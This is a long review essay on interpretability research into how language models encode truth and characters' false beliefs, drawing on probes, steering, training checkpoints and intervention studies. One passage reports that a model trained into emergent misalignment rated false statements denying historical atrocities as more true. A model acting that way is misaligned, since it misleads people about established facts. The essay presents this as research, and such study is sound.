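*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that language models' representations of whether a statement is true degrade under superficial changes in how the input is presented. This happened across several probing methods, model families and datasets. The representations were no more robust where the model usually answered correctly on a standard benchmark.

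*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* connects changes in probe accuracy to a known weakness of benchmarks, whose scores can change when someone paraphrases or reformats the questions. The model's knowledge may be sound but its performance unreliable, or the knowledge itself may depend on the form of the question. The paper concludes that brittle knowledge probably plays a key role, though it doesn't rule out other causes. It also concludes that models judge a statement's truth by its superficial resemblance to their training data.

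This seems to conflict with the results for the oracle probes, which remained accurate under all four changes. The difference may come from the task. A model has to judge a general fact from what it learned in training, whereas a few words of the story may be enough to determine the oracle label, and none of the four changes altered those words. The stable oracle scores are therefore weak evidence that models represent truth robustly in general.

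If resemblance to training text also matters for decoding characters' beliefs, random tokens should lower protagonist accuracy more than "In the end", which is ordinary English. Bortoletto and colleagues' published curves could show whether this happened, but comparing accuracy at each model's best layer would require the underlying values.

Sturgeon and colleagues changed the context much more by having Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct play 15 characters, ten of them historical figures and five generic types from past eras. In one condition, a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) described the character. In another, the prompt contained up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, without the character's name. Neither method changes the model's parameters, so they reused the truth probe they had fitted to the model without a character.

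For each character, the experiment used 120 statements that are false today but that the character would have believed. For Darwin, one of these was that a luminiferous ether transmits light. It also used 120 false statements on matching topics that the character would also have thought false. The experiment measured how the probe's scores for each group changed when the model played the character.

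With the system prompt, the model answered all the questions about its identity in character. The probe's scores for false statements that the character would have believed fell less than its scores for other false statements, by 0.86 on the probe's scale, and this gap was positive for all 15 characters. With 32 questions and answers, the gap was 0.46. Neither neutral facts of the same length nor facts from other characters' lives reproduced the effect, so it depended on the content of the prompt and not just its length. The random-token test has no such control.

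Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that prompting changes what the model asserts but has little effect on what it represents as true. Yet the probe's score for a sentence depended somewhat on whose view the context had set up, although the sentence was false in every context. The score resembles the protagonist label in depending on the agent, but the difference is in average scores, so it doesn't show that a probe could decode Darwin's beliefs item by item. Reusing the probe also assumes that its direction still fits the new context, but a direction can move when only the prompt changes, as the made-up example shows.

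The researchers moved the statement from the user's message to the model's own reply, and the results did not change significantly. They fitted new truth probes for models with new parameters. One of these models had *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples causes bad behaviour in many other contexts. At layer 56, its truth direction had a cosine of about 0.58 with the original direction. With the new probe, the scores of false statements that denied historical atrocities or praised those responsible rose by 0.28, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. The original probe gave an equal or larger rise, so the finding did not depend on which probe they used.

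A cosine of 0.58 corresponds to an angle of about 55 degrees, which sounds large, but a probe can survive such a rotation. Under the assumptions that convert accuracy into $d'$, and with the same spread in every direction of the activation space, an old direction at angle $\theta$ to the best new one gives

$$d'_{\text{old}} = d'_{\text{new}} \cos\theta$$

A refitted probe with 95% accuracy has a $d'$ of about 3.3. If the cosine between the old and refitted directions is 0.58, the old probe would have a $d'$ of 1.9, which gives 83% accuracy. If the refitted probe scored 87%, the old one would score about 74%. These estimates assume that activations vary equally in all directions. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so the actual loss could be much larger or smaller. Measuring the old probe's accuracy on the new prompt is therefore a better test than comparing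 the directions by cosine.

Zhu and colleagues steered Mistral on ToMi with directions from BigToM, although the two datasets' stories are worded very differently. This is the closest evidence for characters' beliefs, but the directions came from joint probes, so it doesn't establish that a direction for the protagonist's belief carries over to other wording or other belief verbs.

Testing this directly would take little extra work, because Bortoletto and colleagues already needed activations for all five prompts to measure accuracy. Fitting a protagonist probe on each prompt and testing it on the other four would show how much of each fall in accuracy comes from lost information and how much from a change in the direction that encodes the belief. Repeating this for base and tuned models would show whether tuning makes the direction more stable across prompts.

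## Answers to false-belief questions across model sizes and training checkpoints

Bortoletto and colleagues probed only finished models, so their results can't show when in training a character's belief becomes decodable. Probing pretraining checkpoints could show this, but no published study seems to have done so for characters' beliefs. Studies that track false-belief performance through pretraining score the models' answers. Those answers are therefore the main evidence on timing, but how much they reveal about belief representations depends on how they relate to probe scores.

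### How an answer relates to a probe

Consider a story in which David stores some wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. The story ends "David thinks the wine is in the", and a researcher compares the probabilities that the model gives to "garage" and "fridge" as the next word. The model computes these from the vector $x$ that leaves its final layer at the last token, using a fixed weight vector $u$ for every token in its vocabulary. If each place is a single token, then

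$$\ln\frac{p(\text{garage})}{p(\text{fridge})} = (u_{\text{garage}} - u_{\text{fridge}})\cdot x$$

The right-hand side has the same form as the score $z$ of a linear probe without a constant, but its weights come from the model's training rather than from fitting a probe to the labels.

If a model answers "garage" when David missed the move and "fridge" when he watched it, the information that separates the two cases must be linearly available in its final layer, at least for this story. If the model answers wrongly, the information may still be present along a different direction or in an earlier layer, where a fitted probe could find it.

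Correct answers are also weak evidence of a general representation of belief. A model can answer each story using the weight vectors for that story's answer words, such as "box" and "basket", while a probe for the protagonist's belief has to use one direction for every story.

### Answers and probe scores in Llama-2

Bortoletto and colleagues also tested their models on BigToM questions about what the character believes. They took the more probable answer as the model's choice, which works for both base and tuned models. The table gives Llama-2's results before steering, in per cent. A story counts as "both right" if the model answered correctly both in the version where the character sees the change and in the one where she misses it. The "both wrong" column is derived from the other three scores, and the probe scores are the estimates from the plots.

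| Model | True belief | False belief | Both right | Both wrong | Best protagonist probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44 | 44 | 44 | 56 | 62 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 56 | 56 | 55 | 43 | 82 |
| Llama-2-13B | 52 | 44 | 35 | 39 | 72 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 84 | 56 | 47 | 7 | 83 |
| Llama-2-70B | 90 | 87 | 78 | 1 | 87 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 69 | 75 | 56 | 12 | 92 |

The 7-billion-parameter base model, Llama-2-7B, had an odd pattern of scores: it was right on both versions of 44% of the stories and wrong on both versions of the rest. The correct answer differs between the two versions, so a model that ignores the ending and always names the same milk would get exactly one right. To get both wrong, a model has to answer "oat milk" when Noor saw the swap and "almond milk" when she didn't, and it is hard to think of a reading of the story that would produce those answers.

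The model would get this result if it always chose the first of the two listed options, or always the second, provided that the correct option was in the same position in both versions. It would then be right in the 44% of stories where the correct answer was in the position it chose. A model that always chose the other position would score 56%, almost exactly what the chat model scored. Llama-2-7B also scored 44% in every column on two other BigToM tasks. The 12-point gain from tuning at this size may therefore reflect only a change in which position the model chooses, while the probe's accuracy on the same pair of models rose by 20 points. If so, the chat model's activations carried information about Noor's belief that its answers did not reflect.

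At 70 billion parameters, tuning raised the best probe's accuracy by about 5 points but lowered the share of stories with both versions answered correctly from 78% to 56%. With about 100 test stories, the difference between two such shares has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so the drop is too large to be noise. The base model's answers averaged 88.5% accuracy over the two versions, about the same as its best probe. The chat model's answers averaged 72%, 20 points below its best probe.

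Scores on the other two tasks rose after tuning. One task asks what the character will do next, and the share of stories with both versions answered correctly rose slightly, from 48% to 52%. The other describes what the character does and asks which belief explains it, and the share rose from 32% to 52%. Bortoletto and colleagues don't explain why the chat model did worse on the plain belief question. The lack of a chat template could have lowered its score, but would probably have lowered its scores on all three tasks.

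Llama-2-70B answered 87% of the false-belief questions correctly when asked about the character's belief but only 52% when asked about her next action. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a related gap between models' stated predictions of other people's mental states and their own behavior, which doesn't always match those predictions.

The six Llama-2 models still rank almost identically by answers and by probe scores. If the two versions of each story count equally, the rankings differ only in which of the two 70-billion-parameter models comes first. Answers are thus a rough guide to large differences in decodability, but a poor guide to the effect of tuning on a given model. For Pythia, Bortoletto and colleagues report that answers changed little with size. The tuned 6.9-billion-parameter model often did better on one version of a story, but no better at getting both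 versions right.

### Model size and two kinds of story

The other studies use 192 passages that Sean Trott and colleagues wrote for a 2023 study. The story of David and Marta is one of its 12 scenarios, each of which has 16 versions. David either watches the move (true belief) or misses it (false belief). In the last sentence, he either "thinks the wine is in the" (explicit wording) or "goes to get the wine from the" (implicit wording). The versions also vary which place the text mentions first and which last, so a model can't score well by always naming the most recent one. A model answers correctly if it gives the old place the higher probability when David missed the move, and the new place when he saw it. The text doesn't list answer options, which removes the kind of preference that may have distorted Llama-2's answers on BigToM.

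*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* tested 41 open-weight models from five families on these passages. Accuracy averaged 56.4%, and the best models reached 74.5%, compared with about 82.7% for 613 human participants who each read one passage. In 14 models, what the character had seen significantly affected the answers after correction for multiple tests.

The researchers then predicted each model's accuracy from its number of parameters, the number of tokens it was trained on, and whether it had been instruction-tuned. Only the number of parameters had a significant effect. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 8 points. This is a third of the rise in probe accuracy between Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B, though the two figures come from different models and stories. The three factors together accounted for only 44% of the variation in accuracy. Versions of OLMo 2 13B scored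 highest, ahead of a model from the same family with 32 billion parameters. Seven other models, most with about 70 billion parameters, scored between 57.8% and 73.4%.

When the researchers retested the 21 tuned models using each model's own chat template, average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, but the best models did not improve. So prompt format probably doesn't explain why instruction tuning had no significant effect.

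Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 open-weight models on the same passages and scored true-belief and false-belief stories separately. Larger models did much better on false-belief stories but worse on true-belief ones. This is strange if the score measures an ability to follow beliefs. True-belief stories should be easier, because David knows everything the reader knows and the model only has to name where the wine is.

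Their scores for OLMo 2, a model family whose developer publishes the training text and many checkpoints, help explain the pattern. The table shows how often each model size named the *old* place at the end of pretraining. Each percentage is based on 48 items and follows from the published accuracy, because a model that is right on 90% of true-belief items names the old place in the other 10%.

| OLMo 2 model | Wording | Old place named when the character missed the move | Old place named when the character saw it | Difference in points |
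|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | goes to get | 25% | 23% | 2 |
| 7B | goes to get | 4% | 0% | 4 |
| 13B | goes to get | 54% | 10% | 44 |
| 32B | goes to get | 83% | 25% | 58 |
| 1B | thinks | 29% | 25% | 4 |
| 7B | thinks | 56% | 31% | 25 |
| 13B | thinks | 94% | 81% | 13 |
| 32B | thinks | 98% | 65% | 33 |

The difference in the last column measures how much the character's knowledge affects the answer. With the implicit wording, it grows from almost nothing to 58 points, so the larger models respond more to what the character saw. But they also name the old place more often even when the character watched the move. A general lean towards the old place raises accuracy on false-belief stories and lowers it on true-belief ones. High accuracy on false-belief stories could come from this lean, so testing whether a model tracks the character's knowledge requires both kinds of story.

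Scores for the same model also differ between studies. Averaged over the four conditions in this table, OLMo 2 13B is right 64% of the time and OLMo 2 32B 73% of the time. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, the 13B model scored about 74.5% on the same passages, higher than the 32B model. Kouwenhoven and colleagues corrected each word's probability to exclude longer words with the same beginning, and they scored an earlier checkpoint. Either difference could explain the discrepancy.

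### The verb "thinks"

In the table, OLMo 2 13B names the old place in 32% of stories that say "goes to get" and in 88% when only that phrase is changed to "thinks". Both groups of researchers suggest a linguistic explanation. A speaker who knows that the wine is in the fridge would normally say that David *knows* it is there, so "David thinks" weakly implies that he is wrong. A model trained on ordinary text could learn to associate "thinks" with false beliefs.

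Human readers also showed the effect of "thinks". In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, the size of this effect in humans was at the 49th percentile of the models' effects, but the effect of what the character had seen was larger in humans than in any of the 41 models. The researchers infer that text statistics can account for the effect of the verb, but not for all of people's sensitivity to what a character knows. They also found that the effect of "thinks" grew with model size, whereas Kouwenhoven and colleagues found it about equally strong at every size in their smaller sample.

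Kouwenhoven and colleagues measured how tuning changes this effect with a logistic regression in which the effects of model size, tuning, the character's knowledge and the wording could depend on one another. They report coefficients in log-odds. If they used the software's default coding, the basic coefficients refer to base models answering explicit false-belief questions.

On a false-belief story, moving from "thinks" to an action verb lowered a base model's log-odds of being correct by 1.11, which cuts the odds to a third. On a true-belief story the same change *raised* the log-odds by about 0.96 (−1.11 plus an interaction of 2.07), or the odds by a factor of 2.6. Instruction tuning offset part of the loss on false-belief stories, by 0.37. Reasoning-oriented tuning, which trains a model to work through a problem in writing before it answers, increased the loss by another 1.09:

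| Type of model | Change in log-odds, "thinks" to action verb, false-belief story | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −1.11 | 0.33 |
| Instruction-tuned | −0.74 | 0.48 |
| Reasoning-tuned | −2.20 | 0.11 |

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also report that both kinds of tuning raised accuracy, by 0.33 in log-odds for instruction tuning and 0.74 for reasoning-oriented tuning. These gains would take a model from 50% accuracy to 58% and 68%, respectively. Under the default coding, they apply only to explicit false-belief questions, where the verb already points to the right answer. On implicit false-belief questions, instruction tuning raised the log-odds by 0.70 and reasoning-oriented tuning lowered them by 0.35. The estimates for reasoning-oriented tuning are uncertain, with a 95% interval of −1.93 to −0.24 for the difference between its effects on implicit and explicit questions.

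Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that instruction tuning gave a modest gain on false-belief stories, while *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* found no significant effect on accuracy averaged over all the stories. Both results could hold if tuning improves answers on false-belief stories but does little for true-belief ones.

To test whether the verb itself drives the answers, Kouwenhoven and colleagues steered OLMo 2 7B Instruct. For each scenario, they computed a "think vector" from the other 11 scenarios by subtracting the activations at the last token of the implicit versions from those of the explicit versions. They then added this vector to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model processed that scenario. The effect was strongest at layers 10 to 12.

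Adding the vector to implicit stories raised accuracy when the character had not seen the move and lowered it when she had. Subtracting it had the opposite effects. On explicit true-belief stories, where the unsteered model did poorly, subtracting the vector raised accuracy and adding it changed little. So steering along one direction in the activations can shift answers towards the old place regardless of what the character saw. A steering method that improves only false-belief answers could be having the same effect. The experiment covered one tuned model, so it can't show whether tuning created or changed this direction.

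### When the answers become correct

Researchers can use OLMo 2's checkpoints to study how these patterns form during training. Kouwenhoven and colleagues took 50 checkpoints from the main stage of pretraining for each of the four model sizes, evenly spaced by token count. They also searched the public training text for the test passages and found none, though the training text probably contains other stories in the style of Sally and Anne.

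They compared the false-belief task with BLiMP, a benchmark that tests grammar with pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one not. OLMo 2 7B passed 80% on BLiMP within its first 25 billion tokens of training, but took at least 300 billion to settle above chance on the false-belief passages. The main text of the paper places these points at 0.05% and 12.5% of training and describes the gap as a factor of about 25. That factor fits only if the earlier point is 0.5%, which would also agree with the 25 billion tokens.

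Once the grammar score became high, it stayed high, while the false-belief score fluctuated from checkpoint to checkpoint. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the false-belief stories fell during training. By the end, its accuracy was above chance only because of the explicit passages. When the wording was implicit, it almost always named the object's new location, whether or not the character had seen the move.

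In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) followed OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters and Pythia models with up to 12 billion through training. The OLMo 2 models were trained on 3.9 to 5 trillion tokens in the main stage, compared with 300 billion for Pythia, so this comparison separates the effects of size and training volume better than a comparison of finished models can.

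Overall accuracy stayed at chance for Pythia models of every size, and even for the smallest OLMo 2 model, which was trained on 4 trillion tokens. Only the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models improved, towards the end of the main training stage. In the regression, the benefit of more training tokens grew with the number of parameters (interaction 0.07, standard error 0.008). These results suggest that neither size nor training volume is enough on its own to improve accuracy.

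Averaged over the checkpoints, Pythia-12B was right on 34% of false-belief passages and 64% of true-belief ones, which puts its overall accuracy at about chance. It named the object's old place about equally often whether or not the character had seen the move, and leaned towards the place where the object really was. Its best protagonist probe was about 60% accurate, which is no better than the best of 36 layers might do by luck. Neither the answers nor the probes give much sign that Pythia represents the character's belief.

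Too little training may explain Pythia's results, since its training ended after about as many tokens as OLMo 2 7B needed to settle above chance. Bortoletto and colleagues suspected that training volume explains why Llama-2's probes did better than Pythia's, and the OLMo 2 checkpoints make that more plausible. The rise within OLMo 2 during training is better evidence than the comparison between families, because Pythia and OLMo 2 also differ in their training text.

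The most striking change occurred in OLMo 2 13B. Late in the main stage, its accuracy on implicit false-belief passages jumped above chance while its accuracy on explicit true-belief passages dropped below it. Over all the checkpoints that Rivière and colleagues sampled, the model averaged 30% on implicit false-belief passages and 50% on explicit true-belief passages. Kouwenhoven and colleagues measured 54% and 19% at the end of pretraining. Both changes mean that the model named the old place more often, so part of the jump is the general lean described above. However, it still answered about 90% of the implicit true-belief passages correctly, so it had also begun to respond to what the character saw.

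Rivière and colleagues spaced their checkpoints logarithmically, so neighbouring checkpoints late in training can be many tokens apart. A change that looks sudden between two of them could have been gradual.

The information must also have appeared by the time answers become correct, but it may have appeared earlier. A probe can decode a belief from Llama-2-7B-chat even though the model's answers are no better than a fixed preference would give. The same could be true of OLMo 2 long before its answers improved. Fitting protagonist probes at the checkpoints that Kouwenhoven and colleagues scored would test this. If probe accuracy rose before answer accuracy, the model would have learned late to use information that it already represented. If both accuracies rose together, the representation itself would probably have formed late.

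### Tracking the scene before tracking beliefs

To infer what David believes, a model has to know where the wine was and who moved it. Rivière and colleagues tested whether models knew such facts with 768 items, each a passage followed by one of four plain sentences to complete. Depending on the sentence, the model had to name the object's first location, its final location, the person who put it in the first location, or the person who moved it.

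OLMo 2 13B became accurate on questions about both locations and who moved the object earlier in pretraining than on false-belief questions, and it generally answered the false-belief questions less accurately. One would expect this order if belief tracking builds on tracking the facts. Probes can also decode the oracle label from earlier layers than the protagonist label, although a network needn't compute things in the order it learns them.

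The same model failed throughout pretraining on the question of who had put the object in its original location. It kept preferring Marta, who moved the wine, to David, who stored it. Rivière and colleagues suspected the wording might be the cause, since the questions used "put" for one character and "moved" for the other. They asked both questions again with "put" and got the same results.

They also tested Marta's beliefs, which should have been easy because she moved the wine and always knows where it is. When the passage ended "Marta thinks the wine is in the", OLMo 2 13B gave the garage a higher probability than the fridge. Among the other models, only the tiny Pythia-14M made the same pattern of errors. OLMo 2 13B was also more likely to answer "garage" for Marta if David had missed the move. In their regression, the choice between "thinks" and an action verb changed the odds between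 the two places by a factor of about 9, and David's knowledge changed them by a factor of about 2.5.

So the model may answer some questions about David correctly by detecting that someone in the story missed the move, without identifying that person as David. The belief probes have the same weakness. BigToM's protagonist label always concerns the one character who may have missed the event, so a probe could succeed by detecting only that someone missed it. In Noor's story, the coworker who swapped the milk always knows what is in the pitcher. Adding statements about the coworker's beliefs to the test items would show whether the probe distinguishes between characters.

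### Answers after SFT and DPO

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also tested the OLMo 2 checkpoints saved after SFT, DPO and RLVR. False-belief accuracy improved somewhat in the smaller models, especially after SFT and DPO. It improved least in the 32-billion-parameter model, which had little room to improve because it was already right on 91% of the false-belief stories at the end of pretraining. On true-belief stories, tuning had little effect on most models, but the largest model got clearly worse, and the smallest got worse when the wording was implicit.

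Rivière and colleagues tested OLMo 2 13B at the same stages. Its accuracy on explicit passages hardly changed, so tuning did not fix the model's errors on stories in which the character "thinks" something that she has seen. Its accuracy on implicit false-belief passages improved markedly. They consider this condition the best test of belief tracking, because the true location is the wrong answer and there is no belief verb to suggest that the character is mistaken.

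A stronger bias towards the old place would also raise accuracy in that condition, but it would lower accuracy on the matching true-belief passages. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found little such loss except in the smallest and largest models. The gain at 13 billion parameters therefore probably reflects greater sensitivity to what the character saw, while a stronger bias may explain some of the change at 32 billion. Both papers plot these results without listing the values, so it is unclear how much DPO added to the effect of SFT.

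Probe accuracy also improved with tuning, rising by about 11 points from the base to the chat version of Llama-2-13B. Better answers after tuning could mean that the model represents more, or that it makes better use of what it already represented, as base models sometimes do when the prompt includes worked examples. OLMo 2 13B had some of the information before any SFT or DPO, since at the end of pretraining its answers to implicit passages differed by 44 points depending on whether the character had seen the move.

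## Interventions that compare the internal workings of base and tuned models

To find out whether tuning gives a model a new representation of characters' beliefs or improves its use of an existing one, researchers can change the model's activations while it processes a text and check whether its answer changes as predicted. Unlike probing, this tests whether the model uses the information. Running the test on both a base model and its tuned version shows whether they reach their answers in the same way.

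### Copying activations from one text into another

In an *interchange intervention*, a researcher runs a model on two texts that have different correct answers, then copies activations from one run (the donor) into the other, usually at the same layer and the matching token, and lets the model finish. If the answer changes to the one that the copied activations imply, those activations affect the answer.

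A whole activation vector carries many things at once, so researchers often copy only a *subspace*, a small set of directions out of the thousands in the vector:

$$a_{\text{new}} = P\,a_{\text{donor}} + (I - P)\,a_{\text{original}}$$

The matrix $P$ keeps the part of a vector that lies in the subspace, and $I - P$ keeps everything else.

A made-up example with two numbers per activation shows how this differs from probing. The first number is 1 if a sentence gives a cup's colour as blue and −1 if it gives red. The second is 1 if the sentence reports a belief and −1 if it reports a fact. In this example, later layers answer "blue" whenever the first number is positive and ignore the second. The original text reports Anna's belief that the cup is blue, and the donor text reports as fact that the cup is red.

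| What the researcher copies | Resulting activation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 1) | blue |
| The first number | (−1, 1) | red |
| The second number | (1, −1) | blue |

A linear probe could read both numbers perfectly, but only the first affects the answer.

Steering, which Zhu and colleagues used on Mistral, also tests whether a model uses the information that a probe decodes. It adds a direction to the activations at a strength the researcher chooses, so it can push them to values the model never produces on its own. An interchange intervention instead inserts values the model computed for another text.

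Researchers can use *distributed alignment search* (DAS) to find a suitable subspace. It carries out the copying on many pairs of texts and adjusts the subspace, but not the model's parameters, until the model gives the donor's answer as often as possible. Like a probe, DAS is fitted to data, so it can also find a subspace that the model doesn't normally use. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, point out that a flexible enough search can match any network to any algorithm. They therefore allow only linear subspaces and count only the effect above that of a randomly chosen subspace.

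### Lookbacks in tuned models

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) used interchange interventions to work out how a model answers questions about characters who don't see each other's actions. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Asked what Carla believes the cup contains, Llama-3-70B-Instruct correctly answers coffee. In the donor story, Carla comes first and her drink is tea.

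The researchers copied the activation at the final token from the donor run. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered tea, so the vector there already holds the answer itself. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered beer, which is wrong for both stories. That vector must have carried a reference to the drink mentioned first, which was beer in the original story.

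Prakash and colleagues call this process a *lookback*. As the model processes the story, it attaches markers to each drink that identify its character and object by order of mention. When the question arrives, the model looks back for the drink whose markers match. If the text states that one character can observe the other, a further lookback retrieves information about the observed character. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories.

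This is a detailed account of belief tracking, but only in tuned models. Prakash and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct because these three scored above 80% both with and without sentences stating who can see whom. That is a sensible choice for studying how a model succeeds, but it leaves open whether base models use the same process. Their behavioural tests do include four base models alongside their tuned versions. The accuracies, in per cent, are averages over ten runs of 100 items:

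| Model | No visibility sentences, base | No visibility sentences, tuned | Visibility sentences, base | Visibility sentences, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.0 | 94.8 | 6.1 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.5 | 96.2 | 43.3 | 91.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.6 | 72.2 | 29.3 | 31.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.7 | 34.9 | 11.7 | 8.5 |

Tuning changed accuracy by −3 to +67 points. The prompt opens with six numbered instructions, one of which tells the model to answer "unknown" when a character has no belief about the container. Part of the gain could therefore come from tuned models following these instructions better. A fair comparison requires getting the base model to attempt the task.

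### Where models separate belief from fact

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, a companion preprint from July 2026, Steele, Wen and Han ran interventions on base models as well as tuned ones. Each text ends just before a colour, so a base model only has to continue it. The researchers used three main kinds of text:

| Test | What the text states | How it ends | Correct colour |
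|---|---|---|---|
| Belief from seeing | Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna | "Carol thinks the cup is" | blue |
| Stated belief | Anna believes the cup is blue | "Anna thinks the cup is" | blue |
| Belief against fact | Anna believes the cup is blue, but in reality it is red | "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is" | blue or red |

They randomised the order of the sentences and reported an *order gap*. For the painters, this is the accuracy when the painter whom Carol saw acted last minus the accuracy when that painter acted first. A model that always names the last colour has an average accuracy of 50% and an order gap of 100 points.

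#### The boundary between 3 and 7 billion parameters

With no worked examples, three models of about three billion parameters failed the painter test, and three models of seven billion passed it regardless of the order in which the painters acted. Qwen2.5-3B was right 87% of the time, but its accuracy differed by 28 points between the two orders. If the orders were equally common, it scored about 100% when the painter whom Carol saw acted last and about 73% when that painter acted first. Pythia-2.8B relied entirely on the last colour, and Falcon3-3B was unreliable. Only the Qwen family has models in both size groups, so differences between families could explain some of the difference in results.

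With four worked examples in the prompt, the 3B model's accuracy stayed at 87%, but the order no longer mattered because the model had stopped relying on the last colour. On the belief-against-fact test, similar examples raised Qwen2.5-7B to 95%, but the 3B model adopted a strategy that depended on sentence order and did worse on the belief question.

Steele and colleagues conclude that the 3B model can attribute beliefs from what a character saw, though only when prompted, but lacks the ability to maintain a belief that conflicts with a fact. The evidence for the second claim is weaker, because one prompt's failure doesn't prove that every prompt would fail. Their other preprint also complicates this claim. It reports a subspace in Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8B and Falcon3-3B that controls whether the model outputs an object's real colour or its colour in another context, such as a belief, a film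 or the past. A subspace found with one kind of context kept 71% to 89% of its effect on others. So 3B models seem to have some mechanism for keeping contexts separate, even if they don't use it reliably when belief and fact conflict.

#### A subspace for the value and another for the point of view

The researchers used DAS to find two eight-dimensional subspaces, one that controls the answer when the text states a belief and one that controls it when the model has to infer the belief from what the character saw. They then used each subspace on the other kind of text. In the base models, it kept 74% to 97% of its effect. The two subspaces shared about three dimensions, so a model seems to represent a belief in much the same place whether it reads the belief or infers it.

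The inference still depends on what the character saw. Changing which painter Carol saw changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer in 99% of cases. Following a stated belief with a sentence about who saw whom left the answer unchanged in every Qwen case and 95% of Mistral-7B cases.

The paper calls the shared subspace a *value slot* because it holds the colour without marking whose view it represents. Intervening on a slot found with questions about Anna's belief also changed the answers to factual questions, with 87% to 95% of its full effect. This held for Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, at five depths in Qwen2.5-7B, and for materials instead of colours in Qwen2.5-14B.

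The distinction between belief and fact appears at the end of the question instead. The researchers copied a subspace there from a donor text that stated a belief about a different object with a different colour. In 100% of cases, the model switched its answer to the colour that the character in its own text believed in, not the donor's colour, so the subspace does not carry the colour itself. The researchers call this subspace a *router*. A separate router switches answers to the facts, and each router achieved at most 28% of the other's effect.

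To check that the models use the routers in normal operation, the researchers removed the matching directions from ordinary runs without copying anything in. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy fell from 96% to 0% on belief questions and from 100% to 2% on factual questions. Removing a random subspace of the same size made almost no difference.

The router could also help explain why the protagonist label is so much harder to decode than the oracle label. When the text ended with "The cup is" and named no point of view, the models gave the real colour 75% to 100% of the time. A statement about Noor's pitcher that names no point of view may likewise lead a model to the facts rather than to Noor's belief. This is a conjecture, because nobody has both probed a set of stories and looked for a router in those same stories.

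#### A perfect probe for an unused distinction

A linear probe in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct predicted with 100% accuracy, at every layer from 1 to 28, whether a colour word came from a sentence about a belief or a sentence about the facts. The data were split by group, and probes fitted to shuffled labels stayed near chance, so memorisation doesn't explain the result. Yet intervening on the value slot at the same token shifts answers about beliefs and answers about facts almost equally.

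A probe can easily decode whether the colour is Anna's belief or the reality because "believes" or "in reality" comes before the colour in the sentence. From the probe alone, someone might have concluded that the model marks the colour as Anna's belief at this token and relies on that mark to answer. The model might still use the distinction elsewhere, for instance to help the router find the right sentence, but the experiment doesn't test this.

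#### Other belief verbs and the limits of the tests

A router found with the verb "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced" in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the donor's colour appeared in at most 1.4% of answers. This transfer is better evidence of a general representation than a probe tested on one prompt layout, but it comes from a single tuned model, and the researchers did not test whether a base model's router transfers in the same way.

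Most of these findings come from tests using three short sentence patterns with a handful of colours and names. The researchers describe the small set of templates as a limitation and call their experiments controlled tests of a mechanism rather than broad benchmarks. None of the texts is a full story like Noor's. The interventions cover mainly models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, so they don't show how the mechanism develops with model size.

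The 7B results also depend on the sample of texts. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on belief questions before any intervention is 95%, 82% or 60% in different parts of the preprint. The base and tuned 7B models both met the researchers' accuracy requirements on only one of five samples, whereas Qwen2.5-14B met them on all five. The effect of the value slot varied less, from 81% to 92% across the 7B samples. Other groups have not yet replicated the work, and it is too recent to have had much scrutiny.

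#### Belief heads in a smaller base model

Another preprint, from August 2026, places part of the machinery in pretraining. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, describe experiments that a system of AI agents designed and ran. The agents gave Pythia-1B texts in which a person believes something that contradicts a fact the model learned in training, and then asked about the belief or the fact. They found attention heads that mattered for one question much more than the other:

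| Heads switched off | Accuracy on the person's belief | Accuracy on the fact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 78% |
| One head in layer 4 | 34% | 71% |
| Three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 | 100% | 21% |

During pretraining, Pythia-1B learned to report the person's belief before it learned to keep to the fact. Both abilities changed along with the importance of their corresponding heads. The model acquired these heads from next-token prediction alone, without any tuning.

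The belief question is easy, though, because the text states the answer. A model that repeated the place or name in the prompt would score 100% on it and badly on the fact question. Pythia-1B did roughly this when the agents switched off the three later heads. The layer-4 head could therefore be a copying head that the later heads override when the question is about the world. That would fit the poor results of protagonist probes on small Pythia models and those models' chance-level answers, since copying a stated belief requires no inference from what a character saw.

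### What instruction tuning changed

Steele and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with its instruction-tuned version. The two models' value slots matched about as closely as slots found in repeated searches with different random seeds, which is as close a match as the method could measure. The tuned model therefore appears to store a believed colour in the same place as the base model. The researchers also found working routers in both models, but they don't report an equally direct comparison of them.

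Tuning did change how the two kinds of belief relate. The table shows how much of its own effect each subspace kept when the researchers used it on the other kind of text:

| Model | Found with stated beliefs, used on inferred ones | Found with inferred beliefs, used on stated ones |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B (base) | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.47 | 0.89 |

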